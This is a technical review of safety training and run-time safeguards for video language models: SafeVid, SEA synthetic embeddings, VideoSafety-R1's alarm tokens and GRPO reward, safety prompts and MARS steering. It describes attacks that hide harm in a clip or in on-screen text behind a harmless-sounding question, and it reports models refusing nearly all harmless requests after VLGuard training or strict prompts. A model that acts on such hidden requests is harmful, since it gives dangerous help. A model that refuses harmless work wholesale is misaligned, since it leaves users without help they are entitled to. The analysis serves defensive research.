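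The perception average includes a score for avoiding invented details, which rose from 0.98 to 1.71 in LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 1.45 to 1.79 in Qwen2.5-VL. This gain is probably real, since SafeVid trains for honesty as well as safety, but it masks declines in the other three perception scores. If all four have equal weight, as the averages suggest, the average of the other three fell from about 0.97 to 0.91 in LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from about 1.27 to 1.10 in Qwen2.5-VL, where the 13% drop is more than minimal.

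### What the descriptions leave out

SafeVid's videos are typical examples of 30 types of scene and were not selected for harmful content, so in most cases the clip is probably harmless and the harm comes from the question. Training on these cases is useful because even a harmless clip can weaken refusals. But the dataset probably contains few harmful clips with innocent-sounding questions, and SafeVidBench is unlikely to reveal this gap because it draws on the same types of scene.

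GPT-4 never saw the clips, so the answers can take into account only what the descriptions mention. If a description leaves out somebody wedging the fire exit open, the chosen answer ignores it too, and training rewards the video model for ignoring it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that text may miss subtle visual details and changes over time. It may also miss obvious ones. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, one of the three models that wrote the descriptions, failed to report any of the brief violence, crime or pornography in tests by Cao and colleagues. Using three models reduces this risk, but all of them work from sampled frames and can miss the same things.

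Better descriptions would help, and video models have improved since 2025. A developer could also have people check the descriptions of a few thousand clips that actually show harm, which would cost far less than having them write 350,000 answers by hand.

### How SEA makes a stand-in for video

Lu and colleagues use no footage. They reason that a training example only needs an input that the model treats as a video of the harmful thing, even if people wouldn't recognise it as one. Their method, synthetic embedding augmented safety alignment (SEA), uses synthetic embeddings, which are vectors of the kind that the vision encoder would normally produce from a clip.

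The process begins with an ordinary harmful request in text. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase, labels it as an activity or a product, and rewrites the request without it. For an activity, it also expands the phrase into a sentence. The cinema question would go through these steps:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original request | How do I sneak into a cinema without paying? |
| Harmful phrase | sneak into a cinema |
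| Full sentence | a man is sneaking into a cinema |
| Rewritten request | How do I perform this activity without paying? |

SEA then searches for an embedding that makes the model describe a video of this activity. It uses two small exercises. One asks for a brief description of the activity in the video, with the target answer "The video shows a man is sneaking into a cinema." The other asks for the genre, with a randomly chosen target such as "The video is a documentary." If E is the embedding and P the projector, the quantity to minimise is

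L(E) = −½ · [ log Pr(y_c | x_c, P(E)) + log Pr(y_s | x_s, P(E)) ]

where x_c and y_c are the question and target answer about content, and x_s and y_s are those about style. Suppose the model at first gives the target description a probability of 0.001 and the target genre 0.1. The loss is then ½ × (6.91 + 2.30) = 4.61. If a better embedding raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.16.

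Unlike in normal training, the whole model stays frozen and only the input changes. The search starts from the encoder's output for a blank video and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss. Every ten steps, the software checks whether the model gives the target answers, and it stops when both answers match the targets closely enough or after 100 rounds.

Lu and colleagues place the embedding between the encoder and the projector because developers usually freeze the encoder but keep training the projector. Vectors in the encoder's format therefore remain valid and can be mixed with real videos in the same training run. A model with a different encoder would need a new set of vectors.

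### The cost and quality of the embeddings

Each embedding for Qwen2-VL-7B took an average of 20.4 seconds on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. At that speed, 3,000 take about 17 hours, and splitting the work across several cards shortens this. The process also doesn't require anyone to find, watch or label harmful footage.

The search met its stopping criteria for 93.7% of the embeddings. However, when Lu and colleagues asked about the content in three other wordings, only 69.5% of the video model's answers contained the target phrase, compared with 87.8% for a model that takes images and 97.2% for one that takes audio. Some video embeddings therefore worked with the question used to create them but not with a paraphrase. Lu and colleagues kept the failed embeddings in the training data and suggest filtering them out in future.

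The embeddings also resemble one another. The average cosine distance between them, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles, was only 0.070. The exercise about genre is meant to make them more varied, but the distance was nearly the same without it (0.067). The embeddings may stay close together because they all start from the same blank video. Lu and colleagues don't give the distance between real videos for comparison.

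### Training on the embeddings

The training set contains 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text requests from SafeRLHF, an existing safety dataset. Each training example combines an embedding, a sentence telling the model that the video shows an activity or a product, the rewritten request, and a safe answer. The rewritten request no longer mentions the harm, so the model has to infer it from the embedding.

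Many of the supposedly safe answers in SafeRLHF contained harmful content, so Lu and colleagues had Llama 2 write new answers to the harmful requests. As a result, the model in the published examples refuses with Llama 2's stock phrase, "I cannot fulfill your request. I'm just an AI assistant". A model trained with SafeVid would more likely explain its refusal and suggest an alternative.

The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B on this data using either supervised fine-tuning on the safe answers or DPO on preference pairs. For comparison, they also trained it on the same examples as plain text, and on versions that replaced the embeddings with clips from CogVideoX-2b, a small video generator.

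### VA-SafetyBench and the results

Lu and colleagues tested the trained models on VA-SafetyBench, which they made by adapting MM-SafetyBench, a still-image test, to video and audio. Its video part has 972 requests about eight kinds of harm, including fraud, hate speech and privacy violations. They left out legal, financial and health advice because they thought requiring refusals there would be too strict.

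Each request comes in four versions. One is plain text that states the harm. The other three are benign-worded queries, in which the question refers only to something in the video. The harm appears in a generated clip, in written words on the screen, or in a clip followed by written words. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against Qwen2-VL-7B, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Training | Text only | Generated clip | Written words | Clip and words | Average |
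|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 20.2% | 40.7% | 71.1% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning on text | 4.3% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuning on generated clips | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuning on SEA embeddings | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.34% |
| DPO on text | 2.8% | 3.7% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| DPO on generated clips | 3.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| DPO on SEA embeddings | 1.8% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 3.56% |

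The published comparison gives the untrained model an average of 52.7%, but the paper's full results give 34.5%. Two of the conflicting entries, 64.4% and 71.1%, match the scores for two ways of combining a clip with text, so they probably ended up in the wrong columns. The first row here uses the full results.

SEA had the lowest average with both kinds of training. Lu and colleagues recommend DPO because it preserves general ability better, but they base this mainly on their experiments with images and audio. In the video model, fine-tuning gave a much lower ASR than DPO. The two versions differed by less than a point on tests of video understanding, and both scored within about 2.5 points of the untrained model.

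### How much the embeddings add

Fine-tuning on three thousand text-only examples lowered the average ASR by 25.9 points, about three quarters of the 34.2 points that SEA achieved with embeddings. It removed most of the harmful answers to requests whose harm was in the video. This is evidence against a strict version of mismatched generalization, in which safety training on text has no effect on video. It also strengthens the suspicion that part of SafeVid's gain comes from safety training in general.

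The model still gave harmful answers about 25 times as often after training on text as after training on SEA's embeddings. The absolute benefit can be larger in other models. LLaVA-1.5, an older image model, had an ASR of 37.7% on the hardest version of MM-SafetyBench after fine-tuning on text, compared with 2.7% after SEA. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) likewise found, in a model that takes text, images and audio, that safety training on text or on images with text helped less with types of input it didn't cover.

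SEA also did better than training on clips generated by CogVideoX-2b. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because the generated clips often failed to show the intended activity, whereas SEA optimises the embedding directly for what the model recognises. CogVideoX-2b was small even for a 2024 generator, so SEA's advantage may be smaller over a current one.

Some of the gain over plain text may come from wording. The training requests refer to "this activity" or "this product", and the test requests use similar phrases. Two thirds of the training requests call for a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse in response to the phrase itself. Training on generated clips should have the same side effect if it used the same requests, so wording is unlikely to explain why SEA did better than that method. Pairing the test requests with harmless clips would measure how often the trained model refuses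 because of the phrase alone.

Such a check would also fill a bigger gap, since Lu and colleagues report no false refusal rate. Their tests of video understanding would expose a model that refused everything, but not one that refused every slightly sensitive question. In one slightly worrying example, the video displays the words "enhance military technologies", the user asks for steps to do so, and the untrained model offers a generic plan that starts with defining the scope. The judge called this plan unsafe and the refusals by both SEA models safe, though many people would see nothing wrong with the plan.

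The ASR of 0.34% may also depend as much on the test as on the method, because Zhang and colleagues later reached 0.14% with the same model and test by changing only the prompt.

SEA depends on what the model has already learned. If the model hasn't learned what a particular poisonous plant looks like, no embedding can represent that plant to it. Lu and colleagues give local dialects and regional foods as examples of likely failures. They argue that this matters little for safety, because a model that doesn't understand a subject can't give dangerous help with it. That argument doesn't cover objects that a model can identify without recognising that they are dangerous.

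The embeddings are also unusually clear examples of harm, since each one makes the model explicitly describe a harmful activity. A real clip may only show people walking through a door, and the model has to infer that they are sneaking in. SEA can therefore teach a model to refuse harm it already recognises, but not to recognise harm it misses. Teaching refusal is the right goal if refusal failures are the main problem, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

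Lu and colleagues have released VA-SafetyBench, but their public repository still lists the code for SEA as coming soon, which makes these questions harder for others to settle.

### Whether the embeddings represent motion

SEA's objective does not require an embedding to represent motion. The search starts from a blank video with identical frames and succeeds once the model produces a given sentence and names a genre. "A man is sneaking into a cinema" describes an action, but a still picture could make a model write it. The model can also name "slow-motion shot", one of the possible genres, without any sign of movement.

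Lu and colleagues show that the model's description of an embedding can include details that were not in its target sentence. They made an embedding for a sentence about a criminal laundering money from drug sales and asked Qwen2-VL to describe it in detail. The description included purchases of gold bars and watches, a camera panning around a room, and the man walking out at the end. They take these details as a sign that the embeddings hold rich and realistic information.

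That seems too generous, because no target mentioned a panning camera or an exit, and the language model could have added both based on what such scenes usually contain. When the researchers asked how one could tell that the man was a drug dealer, the model's answer included a large stack of drugs that was absent from its detailed description. The model may have added the drugs only because the question implied them.

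A video's embedding has parts that correspond to different moments. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could reorder these parts, or replace each of them with their average, and see whether the model's description and its refusals change. If neither changes, the embedding works as a still picture in the format of a video.

Whether a request is harmful sometimes depends on the order of the video's frames. A clip of people sneaking in through a fire exit can contain nearly the same frames, in reverse, as a clip of people leaving after the film. SEA doesn't train a model to tell the two apart. SafeVid trains on real footage, which preserves the order, but the model learns to use it only if the description mentions the direction of movement and the chosen answer depends on it. VA-SafetyBench wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model can read the written words, and usually identify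 the subject of a five-second generated clip, without following any movement. A better test would play such clips forwards and backwards with the same question and check whether the model refuses only when people are sneaking in.

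## Training the model to judge the video and the question before answering

SafeVid and SEA train a model on good answers, and the model must infer when a request is harmful. VideoSafety-R1, which Sun and colleagues introduced in the same paper as VideoSafetyEval, also trains the model to label the clip and the question each as harmful or harmless. Training consists of fine-tuning with added "alarm tokens", then fine-tuning on examples of written reasoning, and finally reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues developed the method on VideoLLaMA3-2B and then applied it to two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

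### The training examples

The training set, VideoSafetyThinking, contains 46,000 examples. Each example pairs a clip and a question with a few sentences of reasoning, an answer and two labels, one for the clip and one for the question. The examples come from the same pool of clips and questions as VideoSafetyEval, so the test closely resembles the training data. Sun and colleagues use 6,000 examples for the alarm tokens, 15,000 for the reasoning and 25,000 for reinforcement learning.

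The reasoning follows one of four templates:

| Clip | Question | Conclusion of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Answer |
| Harmful | Harmless | Answer, because the pair is safe despite the clip |
| Harmless | Harmful | Decline, explain why and respond constructively |
| Harmful | Harmful | Decline, explain why and respond constructively |

In all four templates, the question alone decides whether the model should answer. A cinema manager who uploads a clip of people sneaking in and asks how to stop them should therefore get help. The example answers for such pairs give help but also warn that the clip violates content rules, which an honest user may find strange.

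In the published training examples, the two labels come after the answer, so they can't influence it. Any judgment that shapes the answer must come from the reasoning or the hidden states.

### Alarm tokens

An alarm token is a vector whose numbers training adjusts, along with the weights of the language model. Sun and colleagues add one to the end of the visual tokens and another to the end of the question's tokens:

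H′_video = [H_video ; h_video], H′_text = [H_text ; h_text]

Here H is the original sequence of vectors and h is the alarm token. At the last layer, a small classifier uses each alarm token's hidden state to predict whether the corresponding input is harmful. Since the visual alarm token follows all the frames, it can use information from the whole clip. If the question comes after the video, only the text alarm token can use information from both the video and the question.

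The loss combines ordinary fine-tuning with the two classification tasks:

L = L_base + λ₁ · L_video + λ₂ · L_text

L_base is the loss for predicting the example's text, and the other two terms penalise wrong harm labels. Sun and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.1. Suppose L_base is 1.20 and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for the clip and 0.5 for the question. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the classification losses are −log 0.8 = 0.22 and −log 0.5 = 0.69, so the total is 1.20 + 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 1.29.

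The exact weights seem to matter little. Across nine combinations of weights between 0.1 and 1, VideoLLaMA3-2B had a defense success rate (DSR) of 82.4% to 85.3% after this stage. Sun and colleagues mixed in 4,000 ordinary instruction examples to preserve general skills, and they did not train the vision encoder at any stage.

### The reward

The 15,000 reasoning examples teach the model to produce reasoning, an answer and labels in a fixed format. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own responses, and a formula scores them:

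r = r_format + α · r_ROUGE + γ₁ · r_video + γ₂ · r_text

The format reward is for following the required layout, and r_video and r_text are for correct labels. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both γ₁ and γ₂ are 1, while α depends on the labels:

α = 0.1 + (1 − C_video · C_text) · (0.6 − 0.1)

C is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. α is 0.1 if both labels are correct and 0.6 otherwise. Sun and colleagues want the model to be free to phrase its answer naturally when it has judged both the video and the question correctly, and to stay close to a safe reference when it has misjudged either.

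With these weights, an invented ROUGE score of 0.3 and 1 point for the correct format, the rewards are:

- Both labels correct: 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 1 + 1 = 3.03
- One label correct: 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.18
- Neither label correct: 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.18

The formula doesn't check whether the model declined. It distinguishes a refusal from harmful help only by similarity to the reference answer, and word overlap is a poor way to tell them apart. Suppose the reference is "You should not use the side door without paying." An answer that leaves out "not" shares eight of the nine words and scores about 0.94 on a common version of ROUGE. The refusal "That would be illegal, so I can't help" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

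### Comparing answers within a group

The method of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same request, and each response's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO needs no separate model to estimate how good a typical response would be.

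Here is an invented group of four responses to the question "How do I sneak into a cinema without paying?", asked about a clip of people doing so. All four follow the format.

| Response | Correct labels | ROUGE | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines | Both | 0.5 | 3.05 | +0.88 |
| B: explains how | Both | 0.2 | 3.02 | +0.84 |
| C: declines | Question only | 0.4 | 2.24 | −0.15 |
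| D: explains how | Neither | 0.2 | 1.12 | −1.58 |

The mean reward is 2.36 and the standard deviation is 0.78. Training would encourage response B, which gives harmful help, almost as strongly as A, and would discourage C, which declines. Real groups may seldom look like this, because the model has already learned to decline after labelling a question harmful, but the reward does little to enforce that behaviour.

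Once the model labels nearly everything correctly, differences in similarity determine the advantages. If two responses earn 3.05 and two earn 3.02, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if the rewards had been far apart. Lowering α to 0.6 would change the rewards to 3.30 and 3.12, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1. The rule can reduce the pressure to copy the reference only in groups where some responses have correct labels and others don't.

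To keep the model from changing too quickly, training limits the benefit of changing a response's probability beyond a set range in a single update, and it penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen reference model.

### Results on VideoSafetyEval

The table shows the DSR on harmful questions with harmful clips, and the false refusal rate on harmless questions.

| Model | DSR before | DSR after | False refusals before | False refusals after |
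|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 18.4% | 89.5% | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.0% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3% | 95.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

After training, even the 2-billion-parameter model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 86.7% but had no training on questions from the same source. VideoLLaMA3-2B improved in all 19 types of harm. Its DSR on nudity rose from 2.0% to 81.5%, and its lowest DSR after training was 78.0%, on animal abuse.

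After training, VideoLLaMA3-2B wrongly declines more than one harmless question in eight. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because the model declined 15.7% of harmless questions without video before this training. The training may have restored the caution that video had weakened, but false refusals with video are about 19 times as common as before. Sun and colleagues again attribute the difference between the Qwen models and VideoLLaMA3 to the Qwen models' original reinforcement learning, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the two families.

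VideoLLaMA3-2B lost little general ability. Its scores on five tests of video understanding, temporal reasoning and resistance to invented details fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Slower responses are a bigger practical drawback. In a check on 50 examples, writing out the reasoning raised the average response time from 5.1 to 11.8 seconds.

### Qwen models as annotators and judge

Alibaba's Qwen models annotated the clips, wrote the questions and generated the training answers. One of them, Qwen-Long, labelled the clips as harmful or harmless and also judged the results. If these models share a flaw, such as classifying some harmful advice as acceptable, it could affect both the training data and the scores.

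The judge may also favour the style of the training answers. Its instructions reward declining and giving an explanation, and the training answers do both in a set form. The check of Qwen-Long against human judgments used only answers from the untrained VideoLLaMA3-2B, so it doesn't cover the longer, more formulaic answers that the trained models write. In that sample, Qwen-Long passed about 7 of the 61 answers that people considered harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same overall accuracy but passed fewer harmful answers.

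A bias of this size couldn't plausibly explain a gain of 71 points, but it matters more for small differences between methods and for the helpfulness scores. The judge rated the trained VideoLLaMA3-2B's safe answers 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, up from 2.3, but many of the published answers are repetitive. Of the 19 example outputs in the paper, 11 contain reasoning that repeats a training template almost word for word. In one of them, the reasoning concludes that the model must refuse, but the answer describes a woman using her phone and finds no clear sign of harm. The reward doesn't penalise this kind of mismatch.

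### Which parts of the training matter

Sun and colleagues trained versions of two models, leaving out parts of the method. The table gives the DSR on VideoSafetyEval and on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm appears in a still image with text.

| Training | VideoLLaMA3-2B, video | VideoLLaMA3-2B, images | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, video | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 30.1% | 54.0% | 31.2% |
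| Plain fine-tuning | 74.0% | 37.0% | 69.1% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning with alarm tokens | 78.1% | 38.3% | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| The same with harm classification | 83.1% | 40.3% | 77.9% | 41.6% |
| Reasoning and reinforcement learning only | 83.6% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| Everything except the changing α | 81.5% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| Complete method | 89.5% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 80.6% |

In VideoLLaMA3-2B, plain fine-tuning on a few thousand video examples accounts for 56 of the 71 points gained. The alarm tokens and their classification task add another 9. This is strong evidence that much of this model's problem was a lack of safety examples with video. Plain fine-tuning helped Qwen2.5-VL-3B less, accounting for 15 of the 38 points gained.

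Fine-tuning alone carried over poorly to images, but adding reasoning and reinforcement learning more than doubled VideoLLaMA3-2B's score on them. Sun and colleagues cite the view that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the later stage also includes fine-tuning on 15,000 reasoning examples. Testing the model after that fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning would show how much reinforcement learning adds.

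It is also uncertain how much the alarm tokens contribute to the final model, since no version combines plain fine-tuning with the later stages. Sun and colleagues looked for the tokens' effect inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Language models often direct much of their attention to an attention sink, an early token that carries little information. In the original model, the first visual token was a sink. After training, it attracted less attention and the first text token attracted more. Sun and colleagues believe this leaves more attention for informative parts of the frames. But they compared the trained model only with the original, not with one fine-tuned without alarm tokens, so fine-tuning alone might have caused the shift.

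Compared with a fixed α, the changing α raised the DSR on video by 8.0 points in VideoLLaMA3-2B and 6.4 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Sun and colleagues don't report the fixed value, so part of the gain may come from a difference in average weight.

### Longer clips, written words and other languages

The untrained models did worse on longer clips, but this pattern disappeared after training. VideoLLaMA3-2B scored 89.1% on clips of up to a minute and 91.4% on clips of two to six minutes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 91.4% and 90.8%.

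Sun and colleagues also tested the models on videos in which the harmful question appears as written text, while the typed question only refers to it. Training raised VideoLLaMA3-2B's DSR on these videos from 10.6% to 95.7%, higher than the 89.5% it reached on the ordinary test after training. They credit the separate checks of video and question. In the example they publish, the model's reasoning restates the written question and then rejects it. Restating the question may help because it turns visual content into text, which tends to trigger refusals more easily. The test contains no harmless written questions, so it can't rule out that the model has become more likely to refuse any request to answer text in a video.

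Training also carried over to other languages. When Sun and colleagues translated the harmful questions into nine languages, the DSR of the trained VideoLLaMA3-2B rose to between 97.3% and 98.8%. Its helpfulness fell from 4.6 to between 2.6 and 3.1 because it often declined with little explanation. They did not measure false refusals in these languages, and the model may decline many more harmless questions in them than in English.

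### How far image training carries over to video

Sun and colleagues compared VideoSafety-R1 with four defenses that use no safety data from video. Self-Reminder adds safety reminders to the prompt. SPA-VL and MM-RLHF are datasets of preference pairs about images, and VLGuard is a dataset of images with instructions and answers for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. FigStep is an image test, like MM-SafetyBench, and presents harmful requests as text in a picture.

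| Defense | DSR, video | DSR, MM-SafetyBench | DSR, FigStep | False refusals, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 34.2% | 23.8% | 2.8% |
| Self-Reminder | 65.2% | 47.0% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| MM-RLHF | 72.5% | 80.2% | 71.7% | 6.6% |
| SPA-VL | 86.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| VideoSafety-R1 | 95.4% | 98.0% | 87.0% | 1.0% |

SPA-VL cut the failure rate on video from 42.7% to 13.1% without any false refusals. Refusals learned on images can evidently carry over to video, at least when the question states the harmful aim. But SPA-VL's answers were less useful, scoring 2.3 for helpfulness compared with 3.4 for VideoSafety-R1.

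Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to risks specific to video, but a simpler explanation is that VideoSafety-R1 trained on data much like the test. SPA-VL did better than VideoSafety-R1 on both image tests in the table, as one would expect if each method does best on the kind of input it trained on. The amount of training data also differed. Sun and colleagues used only 800 safety examples for MM-RLHF, so its lower score is weak evidence of what the full dataset could do.

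VLGuard's perfect DSR has little practical value because the model declined almost everything. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), who created the dataset, warned in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that training only on VLGuard could cause exaggerated caution. They recommended mixing in some ordinary examples from the model's original training, and found little or no loss of helpfulness with such a mixture. Sun and colleagues describe converting VLGuard to their training format but mention no such mixture.

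The result is still surprising, since about a third of VLGuard's 3,000 examples are harmless requests with useful answers. But it doesn't appear to be an accident, because Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *SafeGRPO* when they trained two newer image models, Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, on VLGuard. The models declined 98.3% and 95.0% of harmless requests in a test of oversensitivity, up from 27.0% and 21.0%. Training only on a small safety dataset can thus make a model refuse so many harmless requests that it is no longer useful.

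### Whether the training covers benign-worded queries

In VideoSafety-R1's training data, the correct response to a harmful clip with a harmless question is always to answer. That is right for the cinema manager. But if somebody uploads the same clip and asks, "How can I do what these people are doing?", that question also sounds harmless. If the model labels the clip harmful and the question harmless, the template calls for an answer.

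Sun and colleagues' method of writing questions makes this problem more likely. One model wrote the harmful questions, and another checked each one without seeing the clip. If a question looked safe by itself, the second model replaced it with a plainly unsafe one. This step should remove nearly all harmlessly worded questions from the harmful examples, in both the training data and the test. For the harmless examples, the researchers requested "positive questions" about the topic. The video language model therefore seldom, if ever, has to combine the clip and the question to find the harm.

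VideoSafety-R1's high DSR on VideoSafetyEval is weak evidence of how it handles such queries. MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and the videos with written questions provide better evidence because their typed questions don't state the full harmful aim. The trained models did well on most of these tests, so they haven't simply learned to answer whenever the typed words sound harmless. But all three tests put the harm in readable words, so they don't measure how well a model infers harm from people's actions.

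Video-SafetyBench, from Liu and colleagues, would be a suitable test, but Sun and colleagues mention it only as concurrent work and report no results on it. Zhang and colleagues did not include VideoSafety-R1 among the six models that gave harmful answers to 48.3% of benign-worded queries. Sun and colleagues leave implicit harm to future work.

SafeGRPO, a method from Rong and colleagues, is one possible way to address this in training. It uses separate labels for the image, the text and their combination, and the combined label determines whether the model should answer. The example of sneaking into the cinema would then have a harmful image, a harmless question and a harmful combination. The manager's request would have the same labels, except that the combination would be harmless.

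SafeGRPO also rewards the model for acting on its judgment. For a response in the correct format, the reward is

R = 0.5 · R_labels + 0.5 · R_behaviour

R_labels is 0 if the combined label is wrong. If the combined label is right, R_labels is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. R_behaviour is 1 only if the combined label is right and the model declines or answers as that label requires. If responses A and B in the invented group had all three labels right, A would score 1 for declining and B would score 0.5 for explaining how to get in. Under VideoSafety-R1's reward, their scores differ by 0.03 out of about 3.

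On SIUO, a test in which the image and the text are each safe but an answer can be unsafe, SafeGRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B's safety score from 86.5 to 94.3 out of 100. Its refusal rate on harmless requests stayed about the same, at 20.0% compared with 21.0%. The behaviour check is crude because it looks for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a model can apologise and then give harmful help. Rong and colleagues also dropped training examples with uncertain labels and worked only with still images. Adapting the method to video would require combined labels for clips and questions, including cases where the harm depends on what people do over time.

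## Safeguards added while the model runs

SafeVid, SEA and VideoSafety-R1 all change a model's weights. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't do that, and one that runs an open model may not want to retrain it every time someone finds a weakness. Three kinds of safeguard leave the weights unchanged. A safety prompt adds written instructions to every request. Steering changes the model's activations while it computes, so only whoever runs the model can use it. A guard model is a second model that screens the requests, the answers or both.

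### A strict safety prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested a safety prompt on their six open models, using 2,510 queries that paired benign wording with harmful clips. With the prompt, the average attack success rate fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. When they added eight example conversations to the prompt, the rate fell to 0.09%.

The published prompt tells the model to look at both the video and the question, to treat a request as harmful if there is "ANY realistic chance" that answering could enable harm, and to refuse when unsure. It also bans numbered lists and step-by-step guidance on risky topics. The paper describes the prompt as asking the model to summarise the visual evidence and weigh it together with the question before deciding, but the published text doesn't ask for a summary. Summaries appear only in the eight examples, where GPT-4.1 had already written them. The strictness of the prompt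 may therefore explain much of the fall in attack success rate.

The refusal rates point the same way.

| Model | ASR, no prompt | ASR, prompt | Refusals, no prompt | Refusals, prompt | Refusals, prompt and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 59.1% | 2.4% | 13.8% | 91.4% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42.7% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 36.8% | 26.2% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
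| InternVL3.5 | 49.1% | 2.2% | 10.1% | 72.0% | 98.6% |
| MiniCPM-o | 47.8% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 92.7% | 98.5% |
| MiniCPM-V | 55.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 95.7% | 98.5% |

With the examples, five of the six models refused at least 98% of the requests, and InternVideo2.5 refused every one. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, answered most requests safely instead of refusing them. Its ASR was as low as the others', so a prompt can evidently make this model safe without making it refuse everything.

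Zhang and colleagues did not try the prompt on harmless videos, and all the requests in this test and their only other one, on VA-SafetyBench, were harmful. The false refusal rate with this prompt is therefore unknown, but the wording gives some reason to expect a high one. The prompt lets the model answer normally only if a request is clearly harmless "AND unrelated to dangerous content in the video". The cinema manager's question about how to stop people sneaking in is harmless, but it is about what the clip shows.

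The examples make this worse because all eight end in a refusal. One pairs a clip of somebody opening a first aid kit with a harmful question. Refusing was right in that case, but none of the examples pairs a harmless question with a helpful answer. Adding two or three that do would be an easy improvement to try.

### Milder prompts

A general safety prompt was much less effective in Video-SafetyBench. When Liu and colleagues instructed InternVL2.5-78B to refrain from harmful text and visual content, its ASR on benign-worded queries fell by 17.2% in relative terms, which would take it from the reported 68.0% to about 56%. The same prompt reduced the ASR by a larger proportion on each of four test sets with still images.

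The two results come from different models, judges and mixes of test questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prompts, though their strictness probably explains much of it. A model given a general reminder must still work out whether a particular clip makes a particular question harmful, while a model told to refuse whenever harm is conceivable can skip that step. Running both prompts on one model, with harmless clips in the test, would show how much each prompt improves safety and how often it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

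Self-Reminder, the prompt that raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only 8 points in the tests by Sun and colleagues, produced larger gains when Wang, Li and colleagues tested it on models that accept text, images, audio and video. On Video-SafetyBench, it raised the defense success rate (DSR) from 57.9% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 34.6% to 80.0% for MiniCPM-o-2.6. Wang, Li and colleagues call this metric a "refusal success rate", but their judge model also counts harmless answers as successes.

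The reminder, though only a few sentences of safety instructions, made the models less accurate on tasks unrelated to safety. On OmniBench, a test of harmless questions that combine pictures, sound and text, accuracy fell by 4 points for Qwen2.5-Omni, 6 for MiniCPM-o-2.6 and 14 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which had scored only 31% without the reminder.

### How MARS steers a model

Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), which D'Incà and colleagues published in June 2026, pushes a model's activations toward refusal when an input seems harmful. It computes the refusal direction from text alone, using up to 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

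Because visual input raises the score on this direction whether or not it is harmful, D'Incà and colleagues first estimate that general effect. They run 128 plain images in random colours through the model and average the hidden states. MARS subtracts this average, μ, from the hidden state h of a new input:

h_c = h − μ

The next step is a one-sided gate:

s = max(0, h_c · d) · d

If the centred state points away from refusal, the dot product is negative, s is zero, and the model runs as usual. Otherwise MARS pushes the hidden state along d. The length of the push is the distance from the centred state to the nearer of two landmarks, the centred averages for text requests that the model answered and for those it refused:

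r = min( ‖h_c − μ_answered‖, ‖h_c − μ_refused‖ )

h_new = h + (r / ‖s‖) · s

(The published formula also adds a tiny number to ‖s‖ to avoid dividing by zero.) D'Incà and colleagues limit the push this way to keep the activations in a range the model learned from text.

For example, in two dimensions, let d = (0.6, 0.8) and μ = (4, 3), and let the centred averages be (−1, −2) for answered requests and (2, 2) for refused ones.

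| Invented input | h | h_c | h_c · d | Length of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful clip | (6, 3) | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Borderline clip | (4.1, 3) | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | 2.3 |
| Harmless clip | (3, 3) | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | None |

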